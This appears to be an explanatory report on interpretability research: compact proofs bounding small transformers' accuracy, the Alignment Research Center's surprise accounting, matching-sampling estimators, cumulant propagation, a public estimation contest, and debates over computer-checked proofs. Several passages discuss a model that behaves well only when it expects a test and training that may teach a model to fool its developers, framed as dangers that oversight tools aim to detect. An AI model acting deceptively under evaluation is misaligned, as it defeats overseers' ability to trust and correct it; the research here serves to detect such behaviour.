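The team's explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 50 gets roughly 12 times as much as 48. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of inputs.

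Each proof in the study has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, a certain calculation on them gives a figure no higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is the record of running that calculation on a particular model. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They measure a proof's tightness by dividing the accuracy it guarantees by the true accuracy.

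In the input 12, 50, 7, 31, the largest number is 50, and the last number, 31, has a special role because the model gives its answer there. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions, so a mixture of 12 and 7 can't mislead the model more than the worse of the two could alone. If the model is right on simpler inputs such as 12, 50, 12, 31 and 7, 50, 7, 31, it must also be right on the original. So the proof only needs to cover inputs with at most three different numbers. The order of the numbers hardly affects the model, so the calculation can also assume the worst order instead of trying each one.

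Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. The attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the input, so the calculation can group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them. The table gives averages over the 151 models. Its last column counts the quantities a researcher would still have to measure to describe a model fully if the explanation is right.

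| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without a trick for adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The trick in the last row shows how understanding can tighten a bound without lengthening the proof. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, f and g, which both depend on a setting y. If y is "left", f is 5 and g is about 1. If y is "right", f is 1 and g is about 5. The sum is always about 6, but adding the worst case of each part gives 1 + 1 = 2, because f's worst case occurs when y is "right" and g's when y is "left". A researcher who knows that g depends mainly on y can move its average value for each y into f. The worst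 case of the combined part is then 6, and only a small remainder has to be bounded separately.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, most of them variants that group the small numbers. Shorter proofs generally left fewer quantities unexplained but gave looser bounds. Some proofs replaced the full table of attention scores with a single pattern that represents a number's size. Their bounds were tighter when the model's scores were closer to that pattern, even among proofs of similar length. A proof can therefore measure how faithful an explanation is, although in the clearest case this relationship accounted for only 41% of the variation between models.

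The team couldn't find a much shorter way to verify the copying step, and they acknowledge that none of the proofs led to a qualitatively new insight about the model. They used the proofs to assess an explanation they had already found by ordinary methods.

### Why small errors add up

When researchers measure faithfulness by ablation, they usually replace the unexplained parts of a network with averages or zeros. In a proof, they must replace those parts with whatever values would do the most damage, because a guarantee has to hold in the worst case. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation".

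Small unexplained errors can make such a guarantee worthless. Suppose that 100 parts of a network each shift the score of the right answer by 0.01, up or down. If the directions are unrelated, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically around 0.1. In the worst case, they all point the same way and the total is 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, a network with unrelated errors will almost always be right, but a proof that has to allow for the worst case can't show this.

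Multiplying matrices makes the problem worse. The attention scores in the small transformer come from a product of several weight matrices. When the team simplified the product as a whole, the error was small. When they simplified each matrix before multiplying and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the guarantee became trivial. They knew that the errors didn't build up in practice, but they could show this only by multiplying out the full matrices, which was the work they wanted to avoid. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors fail to build up.

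The method scales well to longer inputs. For a model that returns the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computing used to train GPT-3. The proof based on three different numbers took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4% on average. The guarantee was 94.1% for models given five numbers and 91.4% for models given ten. But these models have only one layer and one attention head. Gross and colleagues leave open whether the approach can work for larger models, and argue that the obstacle is understanding such models well enough.

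### Using proofs to judge rival accounts of group arithmetic

Researchers have also used compact proofs on networks with a hidden layer of ReLU units, for which published explanations disagreed. The networks learn to combine the elements of a group, which is a collection of items with a rule for combining any two into a third. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, and so do the ways of shuffling a deck of cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

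In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed an explanation of how a neural network combines two elements of a group. Mathematicians can represent each element by a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. On a clock, for example, nine o'clock can be a rotation by 270 degrees and five hours a rotation by 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, or two o'clock. According to this explanation, the network turns its two inputs into such matrices, multiplies them using its ReLU units, and converts the product back into a group element. The Fourier transform strategy that researchers had found for modular addition would then be a special case. The paper gives four lines of evidence for this explanation.

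Stander and colleagues (2024) described similar networks differently, in terms of subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the main one. Both teams claimed to understand the mechanism. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both missed much of the networks' internal structure, and offers a more complete explanation that combines both accounts.

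The paper tests the new explanation by using it to prove a bound on each network's accuracy. This is a demanding test of completeness, because the proof has to assume the worst case for any structure that the explanation leaves out. The proofs gave strong evidence that the explanation holds for a large fraction of the trained networks. Closer inspection of the networks without a bound showed that many of them had learned something different from the same task, so the explanation didn't fit them. But a missing bound doesn't by itself prove an explanation wrong, since errors that are harmless in practice can also ruin a proof.

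### Measuring how much surprise an explanation removes

The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, funded the work of Gross and colleagues but doubts that proofs can ever cover large networks. Its paper *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because it is often extremely hard to prove that something has no hidden structure. For example, people are confident without a proof that about a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, because the digits look random.

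The Center therefore studies what it calls heuristic explanations. These treat parts of a system as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and give a best guess on that basis, which may change when someone finds more structure. For the transformer that returns the largest of four numbers, the Center produced a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the proof based on three different numbers, but approximates the errors instead of using the worst case. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds did, but they are not guaranteed.

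The Center scores such explanations by "surprise accounting". In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin that lands on heads carries one bit. The score has two parts, and lower is better:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts the features of the system that had to turn out a certain way for no apparent reason. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knows the explanation. These correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but both surprises are measured in bits, so we can add them.

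The Center's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its AND gates return TRUE if both of their inputs are TRUE, its OR gates return TRUE if at least one is, and its NOT gates reverse a value. The top and bottom halves of the circuit each combine all eight inputs into one result through their own seven AND and OR gates, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The gates look random, yet the circuit returns TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

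| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss. Specifying that the final gate is an OR and not an AND takes one bit. An OR gate returns TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

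The next step is to compare the two halves of the circuit. In the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other doesn't, while in later layers either both have one or neither does. Specifying this pattern for all 15 pairs of positions takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than they would by chance, with a correlation of −0.125. The final gate should then return TRUE with a probability of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, which leaves 91.17 bits.

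The last step is to notice that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes seven bits, one for each pair of gates. "Not both A and B" means the same as "not A, or not B", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be true, so no surprise remains.

The pattern of NOT gates lowered the total by only 0.08 bits when first found, although it accounts for 15 of the 23 bits in the final explanation. A researcher who added one finding at a time and kept only those that clearly improved the score could have discarded it. The Center built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then negating it, so it knows that there is probably nothing else to find. Researchers don't have that knowledge about a trained network, so the Center suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection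 that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

Under surprise accounting, a list of memorised facts can count as an explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. The method puts accuracy and simplicity on one scale, though the result depends on what counts as one bit. Counting is easy for the circuit because every gate is one of two kinds. Nobody has an equally obvious way to count the choices in an explanation of a language model.

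### Matching the accuracy of random sampling

The Alignment Research Center later adopted a goal that is easier to check, set out in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model will do something catastrophic. A second program, the detector, labels each output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. The average label over all inputs is the probability of a catastrophe. The usual way to estimate this average is to run the model on random inputs, but if a catastrophe happens once in a trillion inputs, the developer will almost certainly never see one.

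Understanding the model could help. In the Center's example, the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the developer also understands the model well enough to know that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating this probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. The second method works only if the conditions are independent. If one hidden cause triggered all three together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

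The Center's "matching sampling principle" conjectures that explanations can always make this kind of reasoning at least as accurate as sampling. Let M be a network with weights θ, which takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, which is a program for estimating the network's average output. For every setting of the weights there is also an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of the weights, with which G meets three conditions for any tolerance ε:

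- Running time: G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run M on 1/ε² inputs.
- Error: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
- Method: G is mechanistic, which means that it deduces its estimate from the structure of the network.

Here E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and inputs, and Var_x is the variance of the output as x changes. For example, if ε is 0.01, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network. G's average squared error must be no larger than the variance divided by 10,000, which is the error expected from averaging 10,000 random samples.

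The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example helps. Suppose the explanation gives 0 as the estimate of a network's average output and contains no other information about the network's structure. G runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A pollster would conclude that the average is about 1, assuming that the untested inputs give similar outputs. A mechanistic estimator has no structural reason to assume this, so it uses 1 for the 100 tested inputs, keeps 0 for the rest, and returns an average of 100/2ⁿ. With 20 input bits, that is about 0.0001.

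If the network really does return 1 for every input, this estimate is badly wrong. The Center believes that such a striking pattern must have a short explanation, and that G should return 1 once it has that explanation. The Center bases this on its "no-coincidence principle", which is that any surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact, if we allow heuristic arguments as well as proofs. For example, a short argument that treats the primes as if they were scattered at random led mathematicians to believe that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

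The explanation doesn't have to include facts that are true by chance. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first 10 affect its output, and it happens to return 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those bits. The explanation should include the fact that only 10 bits matter. G can then find the 49% by checking the 1,024 cases, whereas sampling would need about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%.

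An early version of the principle had no context c, so the explanation could state the network's average output and G could repeat it, without either containing anything about how the network works. In the current version, G has to be accurate for a randomly chosen context. If the context has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, far too many to list in an explanation about as long as the weights. The explanation therefore has to contain information that helps answer many questions about the network.

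The principle is only that a mechanistic estimator can match sampling, because sometimes there is little structure to use. If G has time to check only 512 of the 1,024 cases in the last example, it will do only slightly better than sampling. The Center had hoped to prove that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least slightly better, by the equivalent of a logarithmic speedup. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that this is true for several problems, including estimating what fraction of possible assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But it is false in general. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample and the proof that it works. The original principle, which doesn't require any advantage over sampling, remains a conjecture.

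An explanation is of no practical use if nobody can find it, so in another version of the principle, a second program follows the training and builds the explanation as the network learns, in about the time the training takes. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), the Center hopes developers could use the explanation to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and then train the model to reduce that estimate, even if they had never seen the failure happen. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people.

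### Estimating a random network's output without running it

The Center has made the most progress on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network when each input number comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They do this by calculating how each layer changes the distribution of the activations, without running any inputs through the network.

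For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. If x follows a standard normal distribution, a known formula gives the average of ReLU(x) as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The average of ReLU(−x) is the same, so the network's average output is about 0.798.

If another layer followed, we would also need the variance of the output, which is the sum of the two units' variances plus twice their covariance. Each unit has a variance of 0.341. The units are never active together, so their covariance is negative, at −0.159. The output variance is therefore 0.682 − 0.318, or about 0.36. Ignoring the covariance would give 0.682, nearly double the correct value, and the error would carry over to later layers.

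Means are first-order cumulants, and variances and covariances are second-order cumulants. Higher-order cumulants describe how a distribution departs from a bell curve. The method, cumulant propagation, starts with the cumulants of the input and updates them at every layer. The effect of multiplying by the weights is easy to calculate exactly. The activation functions have to be approximated, so the method replaces each one with a series of simple polynomials and keeps only the most important terms. Tracking higher orders makes the estimate more accurate on wide networks but takes much more computation.

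Wu and colleagues proved how the cost depends on the width of the network, n, which is the number of units in each layer. To reach a mean squared error of order ε², the two methods need time proportional to

sampling: n²/ε²

cumulant propagation: n/ε²

Cumulant propagation is therefore faster by a factor of n. The theorem assumes that the required error is small (ε² at most of order 1/n²) and that the activation functions are polynomials. It holds on average over random weights, as the width grows and the number of layers stays fixed.

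The experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial, and networks with 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. The gain in running time is smaller, because the code spends most of its time on minor steps that the team hasn't optimised.

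Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. In one test, the team estimated the probability that a value in the last layer would exceed 3, using about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take. For events rarer than one in 5,695, sampling does worse than guessing that the probability is zero. Cumulant propagation was typically within 30% of the true value for events 100 times rarer than that.

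These experiments on random networks show that deduction from the weights can beat sampling, but they don't test whether a learned behaviour has a usable explanation. A random network has no learned structure to describe, so the explanation π is empty. Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate a random one, using the method's estimates in place of samples. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees no longer apply once training has changed the weights. They suggest treating trained weights as a mixture of a structured part and a random part in future work. The method also requires a formula for the distribution of inputs, which exists for bell curves and board games but not for the text people type into a chatbot.

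### A public contest between sampling and deduction

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to compete on the Center's problem of estimating the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed computing budget. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but the Center strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

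In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 units. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, reports in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. One contestant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1*, explains why. A version of cumulant propagation that tracked three orders was 46 times as efficient as sampling at four layers, but only 1.3 times at 32, where it was also unstable. Small errors in the estimated means passed from layer to layer without fading. Some contestants successfully used deduction to aid sampling, for example by identifying units that are almost always off and skipping them. The survey doesn't explain the highest scores on the public leaderboard, because those contestants published nothing about their methods.

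For the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, to give cumulant propagation a better chance. *Everything we tried*, by the entrant 504aldo, describes a method that tracks three orders of cumulants and ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard at the time. Public rankings are provisional because AIcrowd decides the prizes by running each team's final entry on new networks.

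The first phase shows that the Center's best published method fails on deep networks even when the weights are random, and modern language models are deep. This doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that a good enough mechanistic estimator exists.

### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

David Matolcsi, who worked at the Center until January 2025, raised a more basic objection. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the second name regularly follows the first in its training data. That regularity comes from American history, and nothing inside the network can explain it.

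If an explanation may include some brute regularities, someone has to decide which ones. "The model behaves well whenever we ask it to" is also a regularity throughout the training data. An explanation that took this as given would not reveal a model that behaves well only because it expects a test, which is the kind of danger the Center wants to detect.

Matolcsi argued that demanding deeper explanations creates the opposite problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity would be better by most standards. But a program that searches for such explanations could use all its resources on physics the model hasn't learned, and never get to whether the model is deceptive. He saw no good plan for directing the search to the facts that matter.

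The Center's researchers changed their position in reply. They had once expected to accept some logical facts as brute regularities, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. By 2026 they held that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation. On this view, an estimator given the rules of chess and the two players' programs should be able to work out how much losing a queen lowers a player's chances, at least as accurately as someone who plays out many games. Brute regularities would then come only from data whose source is unknown, such as human text.

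For those regularities, the researchers propose accepting the simplest set of facts from which they can derive the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a tiny part of the model's weights. "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model, because stating it precisely requires describing the model. If the researchers prefer simple facts, they would therefore have to explain the good behaviour instead of assuming it.

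They also now aim for a single explanation, instead of dividing a limited budget between separate questions as they had planned. This explanation would be about as large as the model, grow during training and record the structure the model acquires. It can omit unimportant details, because the estimator can work them out when a question requires them.

These replies make the proposal clearer but also more ambitious, since the Center now has to explain every computational fact about a network. Whether a preference for simple facts would separate "Obama follows Barack" from "the model behaves well" is an empirical question. The researchers expect to be able to test it once they can explain trained networks in settings that don't depend on human data, such as a Python interpreter.

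## Relying on formal tools that nobody fully understands

The Alignment Research Center's work raises three different problems. First, the explanation it hopes to build would be about as large as the network it explains, so nobody could read it, although it may still be correct and a computer may be able to check it. Second, a readable method may depend on an unproved assumption, and if that assumption is false, checking the method's arithmetic won't help. Third, a readable theory may leave its main term undefined, and until somebody defines it, it is unclear what would count as a counterexample.

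### Explanations written for an algorithm

The Alignment Research Center expects neural networks to contain mathematical structures far too complex for people to understand fully. It therefore wants to write explanations in a formal language that an algorithm can use to produce an estimate. A person relying on an explanation would only need to read that estimate.

The Center's work on networks with one very wide hidden layer shows what such an explanation might contain. A polynomial with a huge number of terms can closely approximate what the network computes just before its final activation function. The explanation lists the polynomial's coefficients in large tables, and the estimator combines them to calculate the mean, variance and higher cumulants. When the Center described this approach in 2025, it did not yet know how to combine the tables efficiently.

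The best argument for unreadable explanations is that a readable one may have to leave too much out. If a network's behaviour depends on a million small regularities, a summary that a person can follow will omit most of them, and a dangerous behaviour could depend on one of the omitted ones. Researchers already accept something similar in compact proofs, where nobody reads the long record of calculations. But people can read the short argument for why those calculations give a valid bound, and the Center has no equivalent argument yet for large trained networks.

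The Center also argues that the estimator doesn't need to be able to verify the explanation. Suppose a program tries a million sets of random weights and keeps the set with the highest average output. The chosen network has an unusually high average because of luck and selection, so nothing in its structure explains the result. A second program that recorded the search can report how the network was chosen, but it can't give a short proof of this to an estimator that has only the finished weights, so the estimator has to accept the report without verifying it.

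The Center's other reason applies to explanations built during training. If researchers could prove that a certain program's explanations lead to accurate estimates, on average over the random choices in training, they would have a guarantee without checking each explanation. Requiring verifiable explanations would also take much more computing time. In one version the Center considers, the estimator's time limit would have to grow in proportion to the number of weights, so a network with a billion weights could need a billion times as long.

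This argument shifts the burden of proof from the explanation to the program that builds it. Nobody has such a program for a realistic network, let alone a guarantee that it works. A guarantee that holds on average over many training runs could still fail for the particular model a company is about to release.

### Why the Center wants to watch training

Building an explanation from the finished weights would be more convenient, since an auditor could then examine any model. Winer uses cryptography to argue that this can't always work. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, a way of scrambling a program's code without changing what the program does. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one a scrambled copy came from.

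For example, one program might sort a list of names by comparing them two at a time, and another by first grouping them by initial letter. After scrambling, no practical analysis of a copy's code could reveal which method it uses, but an explanation of the copy would have to include that method. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, people could still run the network but could not work out its mechanism.

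The Center therefore wants to record each piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. Winer wants the estimator to gain every fact the model learns. Suppose a model learns that certain chemicals would make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer, and people don't know this. An estimator that had gained the same fact during training could still count a plan to use those chemicals as a catastrophe. Winer accepts that this is, very loosely, like training a second model that is known to be honest.

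The cryptographic argument is about the worst case, so it gives no reason to think that ordinary training scrambles a network's weights. Researchers have worked out the mechanisms of some small networks from the weights alone. But a developer worried about a deceptive model can't assume that its weights are easy to analyse. Watching the training doesn't help people who only have a finished model, and the Center doesn't yet know how to do it. Winer writes that its researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure and making it useful to an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

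### An unproved assumption and an undefined word

Winer uses a problem from number theory to illustrate how the Center makes estimates. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 scores +1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. The problem is to find the average score.

Suppose we check 1,000 of the numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. A pollster would divide 40 by 1,000 and estimate an average of 0.04. The Center's kind of estimator treats the unchecked scores as unrelated coin tosses, so it divides 40 by 2³⁰ (about a billion) and gets almost exactly zero. If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is almost certainly within 0.0001 of zero, and the second estimate is far better.

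This method is easy to follow, but it assumes that the scores average out to zero and that they are unrelated to each other. Mathematicians proved the first assumption long ago. In June 2026, Winer described the second as unproved but said that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Strictly speaking, the hypothesis implies the weaker claim that, in the long run, the total score grows hardly faster than the square root of the number of scores, as it would for coin tosses. That is enough to justify an estimate near zero for large ranges. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, which strengthened the justification for the method without changing it.

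Most of the assumptions in the Center's estimates have no such proof. Winer acknowledges that an estimator of this kind could perform terribly. The Center holds that whenever an assumption fails, there is a further argument that would correct the estimate, but this doesn't help someone who has to use the estimate before anyone has found that argument.

The word "mechanistic" is difficult for a different reason, which is that the Center has not formally defined it. Winer warns that his account won't fully convey its meaning, but he roughly takes it to forbid assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to the whole network, its individual neurons and anything calculated from them. The Center also suggests a rule of thumb, which it describes as not entirely correct, that mechanistic methods avoid random sampling. The two criteria can give different answers.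 For example, if we pick the 1,000 numbers at random and divide their total score by 2³⁰, we have used random sampling, but Winer would still call the method mechanistic because it assumes nothing about the other numbers from those 1,000.

The ban is even harder to apply to real-world data. We can't deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, so we have to count. Winer allows this because training has optimised the model to look good to its developers, and quite possibly to fool them, while nobody has optimised real-world data that way unless someone has deliberately poisoned it.

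The Center conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can always match random sampling. Without the word "mechanistic", the conjecture would be trivial, because random sampling itself would satisfy it.

Researchers can still make progress with an undefined term. People used algorithms for centuries before Alonzo Church and Alan Turing gave precise definitions of computation in 1936, but mathematicians needed those definitions to prove that some problems have no algorithm. Similarly, the Center can build an estimator and let other people judge whether it seems mechanistic, but nobody can prove that a network has no mechanistic estimator until someone defines "mechanistic".

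### Proofs that verify and proofs that explain

Mathematicians and philosophers have debated unreadable proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to more than a thousand cases, too laborious to check by hand.

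In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians couldn't survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, meaning that they couldn't follow every step. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians whose greatest member, Simon, stops publishing his proofs and just assures the others that he has checked them. Eventually they accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer was similar, and that the theorem therefore rested partly on an experiment. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is a way to find out whether it is correct, not part of what makes it a proof. If Teller is right, a sufficiently reliable check can replace reading the proof.

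Even a proof that people can survey may not explain its result. Gila Hanna, who studies mathematics education, distinguishes proofs that explain from proofs that only prove. Her example is the formula for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, which is n(n + 1)/2. One proof notes that the formula is right for n = 1. If it is right for some n, then adding the next number gives

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

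which is what the formula gives for n + 1, so it is right for every whole number. Another proof writes the numbers from 1 to n in a row, with the same numbers in reverse order underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together add up to n(n + 1), and one row is half of that. Both proofs are conclusive, but only the one with two rows makes it obvious where the formula comes from.

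The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far certainty and explanation can come apart. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI model Claude. On 20 November 2026 he released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

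- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was part of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and experts had carefully vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

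People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, but they can do this without reading the proof. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an unproved assumption hidden in the 17 million lines. Tymoczko's story about Simon doesn't fit this case well, because anyone can repeat the checks using programs that different people wrote in different languages.

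The certificate doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published no accompanying paper in ordinary language. The communities end their statement by looking forward to work that will help explain the proof's new ideas.

Other mathematicians have started to fill the gap. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide, which reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't prove them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the proof of one essential bound. In early December 2026, a reader of either account still had to rely on the Lean proof for part of the argument.

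In the 1990s, Andrew Wiles completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that specialists can read, so an explanation already existed when Claude wrote a formal version in 11 days. The formal version has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

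In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians need proofs they can understand and share. Such a proof gives readers a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone else's word. They acknowledge that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. On the standard account, these proofs are still convincing because someone could, in principle, turn them into formal ones.

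Formal proofs can also help people who don't yet understand an argument. Slides from Lean (2026) describe a proof by Peter Scholze, who still had some small doubts about it. A team led by Johan Commelin used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze called the software an assistant in navigating "the thick jungle that this proof is". The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that once a result is in Lean's library, later researchers can use it in their own proofs. They can do this even if they don't know how its proof works.

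### Could people understand it with enough time?

The Center doesn't expect people ever to fully understand large networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on a more hopeful view, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything that is important to an intelligence's behaviour, as long as its knowledge falls within a certain class of complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. People may need a lot of time, good explanations, and tools to help them think and remember.

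The threat to this principle is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which a model relies on but nobody can translate into human terms. A concept can be new to people without being alien. For example, chess grandmasters have learned new concepts from an AI.

Following the physicist David Deutsch, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that some minds might be universal, able to understand any other mind in the same class of complexity. They would resemble general-purpose computers, each of which can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. But this doesn't follow from what we know about computers, because a person with enough time and paper could carry out every calculation in a large language model and still have no idea why it gave a particular answer.

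Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a good case that their field depends on the weak principle. If most of a model's important concepts are alien, research that aims at human understanding will fail. They acknowledge that they give no arguments that the principle is true, and they leave it to others to define the class of complexity. Until someone does, a defender of the principle can respond to any incomprehensible concept by saying it falls outside the class.

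The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence that a huge formal object can become more accessible. The original proof has 17 million lines, which would take about 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours to read at the same speed. Much of the original length had little to do with the difficulty of the ideas. Landymore quotes Alpöge as saying that he went for length because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and that he bet most of it was unnecessary.

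Mathematicians can replace a long proof with any shorter one that reaches the same conclusion, even if it takes a different route. An explanation of a neural network has to describe the route the network takes, however complicated that is, so it would be risky to expect that such explanations can be shortened in the same way.

The Center could be right that nobody will completely understand a large network, and the weak principle could also be true. People would then understand most of what the network does, but a dangerous behaviour might depend on the part they don't. An explanation that covers 95% of a model's behaviour could be excellent for science but not enough to rule out a rare catastrophe.

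### Trusting a tool for its record

Kästner and Crook's definition of opacity draws on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. For Humphreys, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know everything relevant about it. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know all of this, given the kind of being they are. The strong form of explanatory optimism therefore implies that nothing important about a network in the right class is essentially opaque to people.

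Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can have good reason to trust even an essentially opaque simulation. On their view, called computational reliabilism, it is enough that the process gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of this can come from testing the code and comparing its results with measurements, checking whether the results hold when the model is changed, the record of similar simulations, and expert judgement. People trust weather forecasts for reasons like these, although almost nobody could follow the calculations.

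Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that people trust only for its track record to an oracle that gives prophecies without reasons. They want interpretability researchers to believe a model's output because of the content of an explanation. This is compatible with reliabilism, because Durán and Formanek set out when people may believe a result, and someone can be right to believe a result they don't understand.

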